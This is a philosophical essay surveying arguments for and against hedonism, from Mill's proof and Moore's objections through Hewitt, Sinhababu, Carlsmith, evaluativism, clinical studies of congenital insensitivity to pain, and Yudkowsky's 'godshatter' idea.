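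The standard objection is that "desirable", in the sense Mill needs, means that people *ought* to desire something, while "visible" means only that people *can* see it. Seeing a thing proves that it is visible, but the fact that many people desire revenge doesn't show that they ought to. G. E. Moore accused Mill of the "naturalistic fallacy", his name for identifying goodness with an ordinary natural property such as being desired.

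On a more charitable reading, Mill took desire to be evidence of value, just as seeing something is evidence that it is there. The fact that nearly everyone wants pleasure would then be some reason to think it good. But people also seem to want knowledge, virtue and the welfare of their children for their own sakes, and these desires should count as evidence too. Mill replied that when someone comes to love music or virtue for itself, it becomes part of her happiness. But he also defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a piece of music is not a feeling. Either he is using "happiness" to mean more than felt pleasure, or he is relying on the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure, which hardly anyone now believes.

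### Do we value other things because of pleasure?

Broi tries to save part of Mill's approach. Friendship, love, achievement, beauty, security and status all tend to bring pleasure, which would be surprising if their value had nothing to do with pleasure. He suggests that we came to value them through their past association with pleasure, even if we now want them for their own sakes. Unlike psychological hedonism, this is a claim about where our desires came from, so unselfish desires don't refute it.

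He describes two ways this could happen. In reinforcement learning, an animal that gets food after a certain event begins to seek out that event, and then whatever comes before it. In affective conditioning, our feelings about one thing spread to another that appears alongside it. Arthur and Carolyn Staats (1958) paired the names of nationalities, such as "Dutch" and "Swedish", with pleasant or unpleasant words, and participants came to feel positive or negative about the names accordingly. Melanie Dempsey and Andrew Mitchell (2010) used conditioning to make people like certain brands of pen, and also told them which pens were better. When participants could choose a pen to keep, they tended to pick the brands they had learned to like.

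If we value friendship only because of a process like this, we have less reason to think that friendship is good in itself. But the pen experiment is persuasive because we already know that appearing next to something pleasant does not improve a pen, whereas we don't know that friendship is good only for the pleasure that first drew us to it. A child may start playing the piano to win praise and later discover what is good about music. Broi also accepts that other processes shape our values. Nicolas Baumard, for example, thinks that humans have an innate sense of fairness that evolved because it helped them cooperate.

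The argument also assumes that rewards influence us by being pleasant. Berridge's experiments on liking and wanting suggest that motivation can increase when pleasure does not. We would also expect the link between pleasure and other goods if pleasure had evolved to indicate things that are good for us for other reasons.

### The experience requirement

Bramble defends hedonism about welfare by appeal to the "experience requirement", which says that something can benefit or harm a being only if it affects what that being's experiences are like. Many people find this obvious. If a stranger in a country I will never visit insults me, and the insult never affects anything I feel, it is hard to see how it could have made my life worse. Bramble argues from this requirement to hedonism in two steps.

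1. If the requirement is true, the likely explanation is that helping or harming someone is simply a matter of changing her experiences.
2. If that is true, the likely explanation is that helping or harming someone is simply a matter of changing her pleasures and pains.

A critic might object to the first step by saying that a benefit requires both a pleasant experience and something else, such as real fame. Bramble replies that this view still violates the experience requirement, because someone who had both the pleasure and the fame could lose the fame without finding out. The view implies that this loss would harm her even though her experiences stayed the same.

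He takes the second step for granted, but it is the more doubtful of the two. Willem van der Deijl has defended a theory on which new experiences, aesthetic experiences and experiences of compassion contribute to welfare alongside pleasure. The requirement doesn't rule these out, because they all affect how life feels. It also doesn't establish that pleasure is good. Bramble defines hedonism as the view that two beings with the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off in every respect, and he acknowledges that this definition would also cover "dolorism", the view that pain is good and pleasure is bad. We need another reason to think that pleasure is the part of experience that makes life better.

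Bramble argues for the experience requirement because not everyone finds it obvious. He says that if something could benefit us without affecting our experiences, it could benefit us after we died, but nothing can benefit us then. Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson had lonely lives, and the world ignored their work until after they died. If posthumous success could benefit them, their enormous fame should mean that their lives were not so unfortunate, yet we still think of their lives as tragic.

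This example is less decisive than it looks. Posthumous fame might have done van Gogh some good, but not enough to make up for years of illness and despair. Bramble considers whether posthumous benefits are always slight and says he can't think of a principled reason why they would be. But van Gogh's life could have been sad even if some posthumous benefits are large. A better test is to imagine that a fire had destroyed all his paintings a week after his death. Some people would think this worse for van Gogh as well as for the rest of us, and they have no reason to accept Bramble's premise.

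The experience requirement also fits badly with attitudinal theories that would allow Amy and Twin Amy to differ in pleasure even though their days felt exactly alike. Bramble concludes that hedonists should adopt a felt-quality theory.

In *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) challenges the value of other goods more directly by imagining a life that has all of them but no pleasure. A woman writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, behaves virtuously and makes her own decisions, but never enjoys anything. Perhaps she acts from a sense of duty, or because she thinks her work is objectively good. Crisp doubts that such a life would be of any value to her.

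Even if Crisp is right, knowledge and achievement might still contribute to welfare when a person enjoys them. Something can add to the value of a whole without being valuable by itself, as flour does in a cake. The example also removes more than pleasure. Crisp says it is hard to see how this woman could care about her own welfare, since caring involves feelings. We may therefore think her life is empty because nothing matters to her, without thinking that only pleasure could make it good.

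### Hewitt on the feeling of goodness

Some hedonists think we can discover the value of pleasure by paying attention to how it feels. Hewitt (2008) develops this idea in detail in *Normative Qualia and a Robust Moral Realism*, and later published a book on the theory as Sharon Hewitt Rawlette. Her argument has five main steps.

1. All our positive experiences, such as pleasure, happiness and peacefulness, share a felt quality that we can describe accurately only as "goodness". All our negative experiences share a felt quality of badness.
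2. We get our concepts of intrinsic goodness and badness from feeling these qualities.
3. So an experience with the felt quality of goodness is intrinsically good by definition.
4. An experience has this quality whatever anyone thinks about it, so its goodness is objective.
5. Actions, objects and character traits are good only because they lead to experiences of this kind.

She calls these felt qualities "normative qualia". Qualia are the qualities of conscious experience, such as the way red looks, and normative qualia are the ones that feel good or bad. She thinks goodness is the feeling of pleasure itself, and that pleasure doesn't represent some further value in the world.

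Hewitt's main example is pain. People who take morphine sometimes report that they still feel the pain but no longer mind it, and some brain surgery has the same effect. Several philosophers conclude that pain sensations are not bad in themselves and that the badness comes from our reaction to them. Christine Korsgaard points out that pain becomes less horrible if you lie down and stop fighting it, although she thinks the sensations don't change. Hewitt agrees that the burning or stabbing sensation is not bad in itself, but she thinks our reaction includes a separate feeling that is. On her view, morphine removes this feeling and leaves the sensation.

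This is a good reply to the claim that minding a pain can only be a judgement or an urge to escape. It supports the view that suffering has a distinctive feel, but it doesn't show whether that feel is the same thing as badness.

Moore's "open question" argument is the usual objection to defining goodness as pleasure. If "good" simply meant "pleasant", asking whether a pleasure is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, but the question seems sensible. Hewitt gives two explanations for why it could seem sensible even if the definition is correct. We often use "good" to mean good all things considered, and we can't tell whether a pleasure is good in that sense without knowing its consequences. We also confuse the value of a pleasure with the value of things we associate with it, as someone brought up to be ashamed of sex might.

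These explanations account for many cases, but the question still seems open once we set consequences and associations aside. Someone who thinks a sadist's pleasure has no value may be wrong, but she does not seem to be contradicting herself. In *Against meta-ethical hedonism* (2022), Carlsmith notes that Hewitt's theory implies that she is contradicting herself. The theory also implies that people who call a betrayal bad in itself are projecting their own feeling onto it, as though the betrayal could literally have that feeling. Carlsmith finds this a strange mistake to attribute to people.

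Hewitt and other philosophers, including Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century, have traced our idea of good to pleasure. Hewitt may be right that we first learn what "good" means from pleasure but wrong about what the word means now. We first learn about heat by feeling it, yet we call stars hot although nobody will ever touch one. If the concept of good has since grown to cover more than pleasure, its origin is not a reason to think that only pleasure is good.

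### Sinhababu's reliability argument

Sinhababu, in *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, accepts that hedonism is counterintuitive. He argues that we shouldn't trust the intuitions that count against it.

1. In any moral disagreement, at least one side is mistaken.
2. People disagree widely about morality, so many moral beliefs are false.
3. When many beliefs about a subject are false, we should keep only those that come from a reliable source.
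4. Our ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs produced all this error, so they are not reliable.
5. Introspection is a reliable way to find out what our experiences are like, and it tells us that pleasure is good.
6. Therefore, we should believe that pleasure is good, along with whatever follows from that, and give up our other moral beliefs.

Sinhababu illustrates how deep moral disagreement goes with a scene near the end of the *Odyssey*, in which Telemachus hangs twelve servant women because they were insolent and slept with his mother's suitors. In the poem, this is a minor part of a happy ending. Many societies have also approved of slavery and genocide. Sinhababu thinks we can infer from other people's moral errors that our own moral beliefs contain many errors too, just as a person who has never seen her appendix can infer that she has one because other people do.

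He compares pleasure with seeing a lemon. When we attend to the experience of bright yellow, we notice that it is bright, and when we attend to pleasure, he says, we notice that it is good. Anyone who had exactly the same experience would be having a good one, so the argument applies to other people's pleasures as well as our own. He attributes some people's belief that certain pleasures are bad to influences he considers unreliable, such as guilt or disgust.

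The argument must assume that there are objective moral truths, since otherwise neither side in a moral dispute need be mistaken. It also requires introspection to be accurate about more than whether we are in pain. Bramble defends felt-quality theories by arguing that introspection often fails. He cites Eric Schwitzgebel, who sincerely looks for anger in himself while washing the dishes and can't find it, although his wife sees it in his face. If introspection can miss anger, it might also be wrong about whether pleasures share a quality and whether that quality is goodness. Sinhababu replies that even Schwitzgebel thinks we can tell when we are in serious pain. We can, but that doesn't mean we can tell whether pain is objectively bad.

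In this paper, Sinhababu concludes that we should *doubt* other values, not deny them. A later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, goes further and concludes that pleasure is "probably the only good thing". This conclusion doesn't follow from the unreliability of our other moral beliefs. Suppose that ten other things seem good to us, and that each belief has only a 10% chance of being true. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of the ten is good is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The beliefs may well tend to be true or false together, which would lower that figure, but then we would need a reason to think that they are false.

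Sinhababu could appeal to simplicity, as he does when he argues that pleasure and goodness are the same thing. Broi agrees that hedonists need some extra principle of this kind, such as accepting the simplest theory of value, or accepting only values whose justification reaches a certain threshold. But Broi notes that simplicity is harder to defend as a guide in ethics than in science, and that in both it has to be weighed against fit with the evidence. Most people's considered judgements are not hedonistic, so hedonism fits them worse even if it is simpler.

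Sinhababu's second argument does not depend on introspection in the same way. He says something is good if everyone, including every possible being with moral feelings, should be pleased about it. He takes "should" to mean that the pleasure would be accurate, as seeing a triangle is accurate when a triangle is there. Since different beings take pleasure in different things, he thinks a pleasant feeling can be accurate for all of them only if it represents something that resembles it, as empathetic sadness resembles a friend's sadness. He concludes that pleasure is goodness, because only pleasure resembles pleasure in the right way.

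This argument would establish that nothing else is good if it worked, but the step about resemblance is doubtful. Relief that a lost child is safe seems to be an accurate response to her safety, whether or not she is enjoying herself. We would already have to believe that pleasure is what matters to say that the relief is really about her pleasure.

### Carlsmith's objection

Carlsmith is willing to grant that pleasure has a distinctive feel and that we are aware of this feel in an unusually direct way, which philosophers call acquaintance. He denies that this helps us to know what is valuable. When we are acquainted with a feeling, we learn one more fact about what the world contains, but we don't learn that we ought to promote the feeling.

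He illustrates this with a story about a physicist named Phoebe, who loves her family and is working on an important theory. She has declared in a notarised statement that she does not want to live in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan, a hedonist, decides she would have more pleasure in one. He drugs her, connects her to the machine and leaves an unconscious android in her place so that her family won't notice. Wendell, who lives across the street, sees this. He thinks Allan has done something terrible, because Phoebe had the right to refuse and did refuse. Wendell also thinks the pleasure of a hot bath is good.

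Hedonists can try to explain away Wendell's judgement about Phoebe, perhaps by pointing out that kidnapping people usually causes misery. Carlsmith sets that debate aside and asks why Wendell should trust his belief about the bath more than his belief about Phoebe. The hedonist answers that Wendell is directly acquainted with the pleasure of the bath, but not with the wrongness of what Allan did. Carlsmith replies that Wendell is acquainted only with the bath's *pleasantness*. A nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, could enjoy the same bath, agree that it feels good and still deny that anyone has a reason to take one.

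Carlsmith thinks this objection applies whether or not goodness is part of the natural world. Suppose it is something over and above nature. If it belonged to eating bricks instead of to pleasure, the bath would feel exactly the same and Wendell would still believe that it was good, so he can't learn from the feeling what is good. Now suppose goodness is a natural property, and is in fact pleasantness. Then anyone acquainted with pleasantness is acquainted with goodness, but Wendell still needs a reason to believe that they are the same property, and feeling the bath's pleasantness doesn't give him one.

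Sinhababu compares the discovery that goodness is pleasure to the discovery that water is H₂O. Chemists could identify water before they knew what it was made of because everyone agreed that rivers, rain and wells contained it. But Sinhababu asks us to give up nearly all the beliefs we might use to identify goodness in the same way, which leaves him with the introspective belief that pleasure is good, the very belief in dispute.

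A defender of Hewitt could reply that Carlsmith assumes a gap between feeling good and being good. The gap is easy to believe in for a bath but much harder for agony. Still, denying the gap requires an argument for the definition of goodness, and introspection doesn't supply one. Carlsmith's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that we have special access to the value of pleasure, but it doesn't show that pleasure isn't good. He says that our convictions about pleasure and pain are unusually strong, and anyone who trusts strong moral convictions in general can trust these. But the same reasoning would support Wendell's conviction about Phoebe, which is also strong.

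Recognising that pleasure feels good is also very different from adopting it as the goal of one's life. Nearly everyone agrees that, other things being equal, there is nothing wrong with pleasure and people often come to want it. Hedonism involves much stronger claims, including that more pleasure is always better and that no state without pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Someone could know exactly how a million years of bliss would feel and still prefer a short, easy life to the long struggle needed to earn it.

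People who reject objective morality can still be hedonists if they treat hedonism as a personal goal, which may be right for one person and not for another. One person may care only about how his own life feels, and another may devote herself to making everybody's life as pleasant as possible, without either believing that everyone must agree. But if hedonism is a personal goal, it doesn't show that someone who cares about truth or friendship for its own sake is mistaken.

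### Does evolution undermine every value except pleasure?

Evolutionary debunking arguments try to weaken a belief by explaining why we would hold it whether or not it was true. Some hedonists use them against values other than pleasure. Crisp suggests that early hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the group with food, esteem and status, which would explain why we now regard accomplishment as valuable in itself. He thinks this also casts some doubt on the value of understanding and individuality. Evolution explains why we seek pleasure too, but Crisp thinks the value of pleasure depends less on other people's opinions. Cultures differ in how much they prize individual achievement, whereas all human beings have sought pleasure and avoided pain. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer also hold that evolutionary debunking weakens the case for other values but not for pleasure.

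The value of pleasure isn't protected from an evolutionary explanation just because people everywhere seek it. If natural selection gave us a tendency to value something, we would expect to find that tendency almost everywhere. Parents in every society care about their children, for example, and the value of parental love is still open to an evolutionary explanation. Street's argument about pain suggests that the value of pleasure is, if anything, especially easy to explain this way.

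Sinhababu offers a better reason for the exemption. Natural selection favoured creatures that could tell what they were experiencing, since a creature that confused its experiences would form false beliefs about its surroundings. Introspection is therefore reliable, and he thinks our belief that pleasure is good is a by-product of it. Our other moral beliefs come from processes that evolved to help us survive and reproduce, whether or not they led us to the moral truth.

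Selection for accurate introspection would explain why we are good at noticing that a toothache hurts. But an animal that notices the pain and tries to stop it gains nothing more from knowing that pain is objectively bad. Such selection would make us right about value only if the badness of pain were part of how it feels. That is Hewitt's thesis, and Carlsmith's objection applies to it. So the exemption for pleasure depends on the introspective argument and can't independently support it.

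A stronger argument for hedonists might be that evolution explains why particular things please us without making the pleasure seem less worth having. Knowing why humans like sugar doesn't spoil the taste, whereas someone who learns that he wants fame because his ancestors competed for status may care less about it. This contrast holds for fame but not for every other value. People who learn how parental love evolved don't usually decide that their children's lives matter only as a source of pleasure.

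Hedonists could also argue that natural selection doesn't explain why we think a stranger's pleasure matters as much as our own, since concern for strangers would rarely have helped our ancestors to reproduce. But natural selection doesn't explain impartial concern for a stranger's knowledge or freedom any better. So if impartial concern protects a belief from debunking, it also protects Wendell's belief about Phoebe.

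## Are pleasure and suffering only signals of other goods and harms?

Evolution can explain why pleasure and suffering exist and why we believe they matter. Some philosophers conclude that these feelings are only signals of other goods and harms. On their view, a toothache matters only because it indicates decay, and someone who thinks the ache is bad in itself has mistaken the signal for the harm.

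### What pain and pleasure are for

The fullest defence of the view that pleasure and suffering are only signals of other goods and harms is LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield's *The Axiology of Pain and Pleasure* (2023). They describe pain as an alarm that goes off when something is harming an animal's body and makes the animal withdraw. Pleasure originally indicated that something was doing the body good. Natural selection favoured the capacity for these feelings only because of what animals did when they had them. It also made the alarm oversensitive, since a false alarm usually harms an animal less than an injury it fails to notice. For example, stretching a stiff muscle hurts even when it does the muscle good.

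People born unable to feel pain show how much pain normally protects us. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* (Zhang, Sharif and colleagues, 2016) describes five adults with a rare genetic form of this condition, four of them from the same extended family. All five had normal intelligence, and all had injured themselves many times. They had all lost the ends of fingers or toes after minor wounds became infected. Three had bitten off the tips of their tongues as children, and three had broken arms or legs.

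*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes three girls from one family, aged 3, 5 and 15, with similar burns, fractures and missing toes. One girl's broken shoulder was noticed only because it swelled, and another's broken shin was noticed because she limped. Cox, Reimann and colleagues (2006), in *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain*, traced the condition to a gene in otherwise healthy people. Their research began with a boy in northern Pakistan, a street performer who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals. He died at about fourteen after jumping off the roof of a house, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Science Surf's *A tragedy if you don't feel pain*.

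Larger studies cover a related condition in which people can neither feel pain nor sweat. In *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) combined their own cases with published ones to reach a total of 181. About 75% of the patients had mutilated themselves, for instance by biting their tongues or fingers, and 64% had a broken bone or a deformed joint. One seven-year-old girl wrenched her ankle, felt no pain, and went to hospital a week later only because her foot was still swollen. In *Living without pain*, Klaitman, Ling and colleagues (2024) followed 63 patients at an Israeli hospital from 2014 to 2023. Nine of them died, and the study counted 1,459 infections, about four-fifths of them in the legs and feet.

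The absence of pain doesn't explain all of this. People who don't sweat can die of overheating. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, this is one reason earlier reports put mortality before the age of three at almost 20%. Survival has since improved. The mutation also causes intellectual disability in most patients and may impair healing and immunity. Klaitman and colleagues report that two of the nine deaths followed cardiac arrest after surgery, probably because of a fault in the nerves that regulate the heart and other organs. The studies of people who sweat normally and have normal intelligence are therefore better evidence of what pain does, even though they cover only a handful of people.

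All of these patients still suffered. Zhang and colleagues found that the five adults had a full range of emotions, including painful ones. So the studies show that bodily pain protects the body, but they provide no evidence about what purpose grief, fear or loneliness might serve.

### Evaluativism

Evaluativists think that pleasure and suffering represent things as good or bad. This makes them more like a map, which is about the places it shows, than like smoke, which is a sign of fire but isn't about it. *Transparency About Painkillers* (2019) applies the theory to a pain in the shin. The experience represents that there is a disturbance in the shin and that this is bad. This explains why the pain seems to be in the leg, and why someone who feels it looks after her leg rather than her mind.

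Evaluativists disagree about what pain represents. Most say it represents bodily damage, but Gray (2019) argues that it represents the badness of extremely intense stimuli. Peter Carruthers extends evaluativism to every feeling with a positive or negative side, which psychologists call its valence. He thinks valence represents value without requiring concepts, so a baby or a mouse could represent food as good without being able to think "this is good".

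Bennett Helm's version covers emotions as well as bodily pleasure and pain. He calls them "felt evaluations", meaning that to feel them is already to find something good or bad and to be moved by it. *Hedonism reconsidered — again* (Szutta, Sikora and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of running into an old friend after many years. The pleasure of seeing her is a way of being aware that she is dear to us. Like perceptions, felt evaluations are not chosen and can be wrong. Exercise may feel awful when it is good for us, and we may enjoy things that harm us.

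### From tracking the good to having only instrumental value

Many critics of hedonism argue that other things besides pleasure are good in themselves. Pianalto (2009), in *Against the Intrinsic Value of Pleasure*, makes the more radical claim that pleasure is not good in itself.

1. Pleasure evolved as a signal that tracks activities that are good for an individual and motivates the individual to pursue them.
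2. So pleasures, as a kind, are valuable because of their relation to other goods.
3. Something that is valuable because of its relation to other goods does not have intrinsic value.
4. Therefore, pleasure has value, but not intrinsic value.

The first premise goes beyond what evolutionary biology can support. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals leave descendants, which is often not what is good for the animals themselves. Sexual jealousy may have helped our ancestors to reproduce while making many of them miserable. To get from "pleasure tracks what helped our ancestors to reproduce" to "pleasure tracks what is good for us", we need a theory of what is good for us. On the hedonist's theory, an activity is good for someone because it is pleasant or leads to pleasure. Hedonists will accept that pleasure evolved as a signal of food and safety, but not that its value comes from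 them.

Even if pleasure lacks intrinsic value in the strict sense, it can still be worth having for its own sake, as a rare stamp may be.

Szutta and colleagues avoid relying on evolution by starting from evaluativism, the view that pleasure is an awareness of something good. Suppose that pleasure is also the only thing good in itself. If a pleasure is an awareness of itself, the account is circular. If it is an awareness of another pleasure, that pleasure must be an awareness of a further one, and so on without end. The same problem arises if pleasure makes us aware of things like food that are good only because they lead to pleasure. They conclude that there must be other intrinsic goods for pleasure to make us aware of.

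They compare pleasure to a treasure map to argue that it isn't the highest good either. The map would be worthless if there were no treasure, and it can't be worth more than the treasure it helps us find. If pleasure's function is to help us find good things, its value should likewise depend on theirs.

The circularity argument works against hedonists who think that pleasures represent the world accurately. But evaluativism is only the claim that pleasures *represent* things as good, and representations can be false. A hedonist could say that enjoying a meal involves an illusion in which the food seems good in itself when only the enjoyment is. This would be a surprising error, but hedonists already think that people often mistake a reliable means to pleasure for an end.

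The map analogy shows that pleasure has instrumental value, which nobody denies, but not that this is its only value. A collector might want an old treasure map on his wall for its beauty, even if someone had dug up the treasure centuries ago. Szutta and colleagues seem to recognise this limit. Unlike Pianalto, they allow that someone can reasonably eat ice cream or watch a film just for pleasure, and they leave open whether pleasure has any non-instrumental value.

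Szutta and colleagues also discuss an inventor named John, whose life is a failure. In one version of the story, he wrongly believes that he has saved the world and found true love, and he is overjoyed. In another, he knows the truth and is unhappy. A hedonist might say that John is better off deluded, and that enjoyment must therefore add something to his life. They reply that knowing the truth is usually better because it gives him a reason to change his life and some chance of succeeding.

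But this makes unhappiness useful, and something useful can still be bad in itself. To find out whether unhappiness is, we need a case where it can't lead to any improvement. Szutta and colleagues accept that removing pain may be necessary for the welfare of someone who is dying and can't be cured, though they would rather call this reducing a harm than creating an intrinsic good. Yet if morphine relieves her pain without reducing the damage done by the disease, the harm it reduces must be the pain.

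### Good pains and bad pleasures

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield rely mainly on examples in which pain seems good or pleasure seems bad. They adopt Korsgaard's test, under which something with intrinsic value has that value in every situation. If pain is bad in some circumstances but not in others, then by this test its badness is not intrinsic.

Their first example is grief. A woman who felt no pain when her husband died would seem not to have loved him. They argue that a widow's grief is right and good, and that if its painfulness were bad in itself, she would have a reason to avoid grieving. This argument is easier to resist than they suggest. People who think a widow ought to grieve still sit with her, cook for her and try to ease her pain. These people seem to think that her grief is a fitting response to her loss and that its painfulness is bad for her.

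The second example comes from climbers, who distinguish two types of fun. Type 1 fun, such as skiing in fresh snow, is enjoyable at the time. Type 2 fun, such as climbing a frozen waterfall, is hateful at the time and fun only in retrospect. Alpinists seek it out, and when a route becomes too easy to be unpleasant, they look for a harder one. Difficult crosswords and philosophy dissertations have a similar appeal. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think these people value the challenge because it is unpleasant.

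Gwen Bradford argues against the view that, in painful activities people enjoy, the pleasure simply outweighs the pain. On that view, the burn of a chilli might cancel out the enjoyment of eating it, leaving an experience worth nothing. A hotter chilli should then be worse, yet many people prefer it.

A hedonist can reply that a hotter chilli may add more enjoyment than pain. Climbers want to do something difficult, and difficult climbs usually involve cold and exhaustion, but it isn't obvious that they want the unpleasantness itself. A climber would probably be glad to do an equally dangerous and demanding route without feeling sick. Anyone who calls a climb "hateful while it's happening" also admits that something about it was bad at the time.

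Bad pleasures are harder to explain away. An assassin enjoys the challenge of a long shot much as an alpinist enjoys a hard route, and his enjoyment makes the killing seem worse. If pleasure were good in every situation, the assassin's pleasure would make the killing slightly better. Feldman handles such cases by adjusting the value of a pleasure according to whether the person deserves it. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield object that if the value belongs to the pleasure itself, it is mysterious how what somebody deserves could change it.

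The assassin's pleasure, like the sadist's, counts against the claim that pleasure has intrinsic value, but not against the claim that it is often good for its own sake. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield acknowledge that something can have extrinsic value without being merely instrumental. They therefore need a further reason to think that an innocent person's pleasure, which nobody finds objectionable, is good only for what it leads to. A hedonist could also say that we object to the character that the assassin's enjoyment reveals rather than to the enjoyment itself.

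They also point out that tastes can reverse. Most people dislike coffee at first and later enjoy it, and it would be strange if repetition made something bad in itself become good in itself. But if the taste of coffee is only a cause of pleasure or displeasure, nothing bad in itself has become good, because the taste has only gone from causing a bad experience to causing a good one.

Bradford objects that it is hard to believe pain is only instrumentally bad when we consider the excruciating and undeserved suffering of someone we love. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield answer that she has inferred badness from unpleasantness. They think an experience is good or bad because of what it does, not how it feels. A child finds a measles vaccination unpleasant, but it isn't bad for her. The same is true of the misery of opioid withdrawal.

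They add that they would generally prefer a painless treatment to a painful one, which is hard to reconcile with their theory. Suppose two vaccines work equally well, but one causes an hour of severe pain with no lasting effects. If the pain isn't bad, there is no obvious reason to choose the other vaccine. We could say the painful one is merely more *unpleasant*, but if unpleasantness is by itself a reason to avoid something, it counts against the vaccine just as badness would.

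### Hedonic instrumentalism

A contributor to an online discussion has proposed a similar position called "hedonic instrumentalism", which judges feelings by the actions they cause. On this view, happiness is good if it leads people to do good, bad if it leads them to do harm, and "sterile" and arguably pointless if it has no effects. The position relies on a separate theory of value to define good and bad results.

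Hedonic instrumentalists object that hedonism seems to endorse passive bliss. If only feelings matter in themselves, a world in which everyone lies in permanent bliss and does nothing would be ideal. The absence of side effects would be an advantage, because nothing would disturb the bliss. A hedonic instrumentalist thinks that someone who wants this overlooks the rest of the world.

The position comes in three versions:

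- **Strong:** people can already, to some extent, make plans, carry them out and do a great deal of good without needing much passion to drive them.
- **Weak:** ways of doing this may exist, or we might discover them if we looked hard enough, and we probably should look.
- **Sceptical:** even if no such methods exist and they aren't worth looking for, hedonism is still an unimpressive theory of what is valuable.

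The person who proposed these versions did not endorse the strong one, because it isn't clear that such methods exist. Both versions are mainly claims about psychology. If people could do good without strong feelings, feelings would be less useful than we thought, but that would not settle whether they are valuable in themselves. A doctor who works just as well when she is miserable still has a reason to prefer being happy.

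Only the sceptical version directly rejects hedonism, and it rests mostly on the intuition that sterile bliss is pointless. Sterile suffering is a better test. Suppose a patient wakes during an operation, paralysed by the anaesthetic and in agony. The pain does her no physical harm, and a drug erases her memory of it before anyone finds out, so her agony has no effect on what she or anyone else does. If feelings matter only through the actions they cause, her agony doesn't matter. Even people who see no point in sterile bliss are unlikely to accept this.

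### Can something with a function also matter in itself?

LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield think anyone who claims that pain is bad in itself needs to explain how a capacity that evolved because it was useful could produce such a feeling. But they acknowledge that the evolutionary account is logically compatible with pain being intrinsically bad, so their case depends on the examples of good pains and bad pleasures.

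Many things we value for their own sakes, probably including curiosity and parental love, first appeared because they were useful. LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield themselves think that good will and virtue have intrinsic value, and the capacities that make people virtuous also evolved. If things that evolved for their effects could have only instrumental value, virtue would have only instrumental value too.

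A debunking argument might still succeed against some pleasures. Katz (2008) considers whether pleasure's apparent value is a misleading projection of our desires or pursuits. He thinks neuroscience may show that this is true of some positive feelings, but apparently not all. A gambler's excitement before a bet, for example, may be mostly a desire to place it, but the contentment of lying in a warm bath doesn't seem to be a projection of any desire or pursuit.

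We can also separate pain's function from how it feels. Zhang and colleagues advise patients who feel no pain to check their hands, feet and joints every day for injuries. Suppose a painless device detected every injury and made the wearer protect the injured part. If pain mattered only as a warning of injury, we should be indifferent between pain and the device. Almost everyone would choose the device, and the obvious explanation is that they want to avoid the feeling of pain.

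### The messenger objection

A painkiller removes pain without healing the injury. If pain is only a signal of damage, it is unclear why taking a painkiller makes sense. It would be like a king executing the messenger who told him he had lost a battle, which does not undo the loss.

*Killing the messenger* (Jacobson 2013) uses this problem to argue against strong representationalism, the view that an experience feels the way it does because of what it represents. On the evaluativist version of this view, a pain is painful because it represents the state of the body as bad. Taking an aspirin for an injured ankle is perfectly reasonable, but on this view someone who knows that it will not mend the ankle should regard taking it as pointless. Jacobson concludes that representationalism leaves out the painfulness of pain.

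Evaluativists could answer that pain has bad effects, such as keeping people awake. But we also take aspirin for headaches that aren't stopping us from doing anything. Mitchell, in *Can Evaluativism about Unpleasant Pains meet the Normative Condition?*, considers a torturer who drills into someone's tooth. The damage to the tooth and the fear are bad for the victim, but arguably the unpleasantness of the pain is also non-instrumentally bad for him. If the torturer switched to a device that caused the same pain but left the tooth intact, the victim would be little better off.

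Brian Cutter and Michael Tye reply that representationalism does not make it irrational to take painkillers. One defence of this distinguishes what makes an experience painful from why we have reason to avoid it. Perhaps a pain is painful because it represents damage as bad, and such an experience is worth avoiding even when we can't do anything about the damage. Suppose that a drug gave a woman vivid hallucinations of her son drowning. They would be horrible because of what they represent, and she would have good reason to want them to stop even if she knew that he was safe at home.

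The hallucination example is persuasive partly because the hallucination would upset her, and a critic could ask the evaluativist to explain why being upset is bad. But if the reply works, it supports evaluativism while undermining attempts to use evaluativism to show that feelings are mere signals, because it defends painkillers by accepting that we have reason to get rid of the experience itself. So Jacobson and her critics can disagree about what pain is and still agree that a person in pain has reason to be concerned about the experience as well as the injury.

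In *Not Only a Messenger*, Jacobson develops an alternative in which pain represents the state of the body, and its painfulness consists in a frustrated desire-like attitude to that state. The badness of pain would then depend on an attitude, as Broi argues the value of pleasure does, but pain would not be merely an indicator of damage.

Evaluativism may be a better account of grief than of a toothache. Grief responds to reasons in a way that a toothache doesn't, since a father grieving for his daughter would stop if he learned that she was alive. A pill that stopped a toothache would be welcome, but a pill that made him feel nothing about her death would seem to cut him off from something he ought to care about, though he might sensibly take something to help him sleep.

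### Yudkowsky's "godshatter" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, argues that evolution left human beings with many separate ends. Natural selection favours only the spread of an organism's genes. But our ancestors couldn't work out which actions would spread their genes, so they evolved simpler desires that usually had that effect, such as those for food, sex, company and status. We now want these things for themselves, so a couple who use contraception are not mistaken in wanting sex without reproduction. Yudkowsky calls these desires "godshatter", a word from a science-fiction novel, because they resemble fragments of a single larger purpose.

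The argument helps to explain how something with a function can also become an end. People can go on wanting the taste of sugar when it is no longer useful to them. The same explanation applies to curiosity and friendship, and this is awkward for hedonists. If natural selection led us to want pleasure for its own sake because it aided reproduction, it could easily have done the same with other things that aided reproduction.

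Critics reply that someone with many desires may, on reflection, have few values. The human brain is full of complications that nobody would want to preserve, such as the ease with which some people become addicted to gambling. Boredom may be another example, since the fact that we get bored doesn't mean we should want people in the future to get bored. Someone who examined all her desires carefully might decide that only a few, or only the desire for pleasure, should guide her life. On this view, we need a positive reason to count a desire as one of our values.

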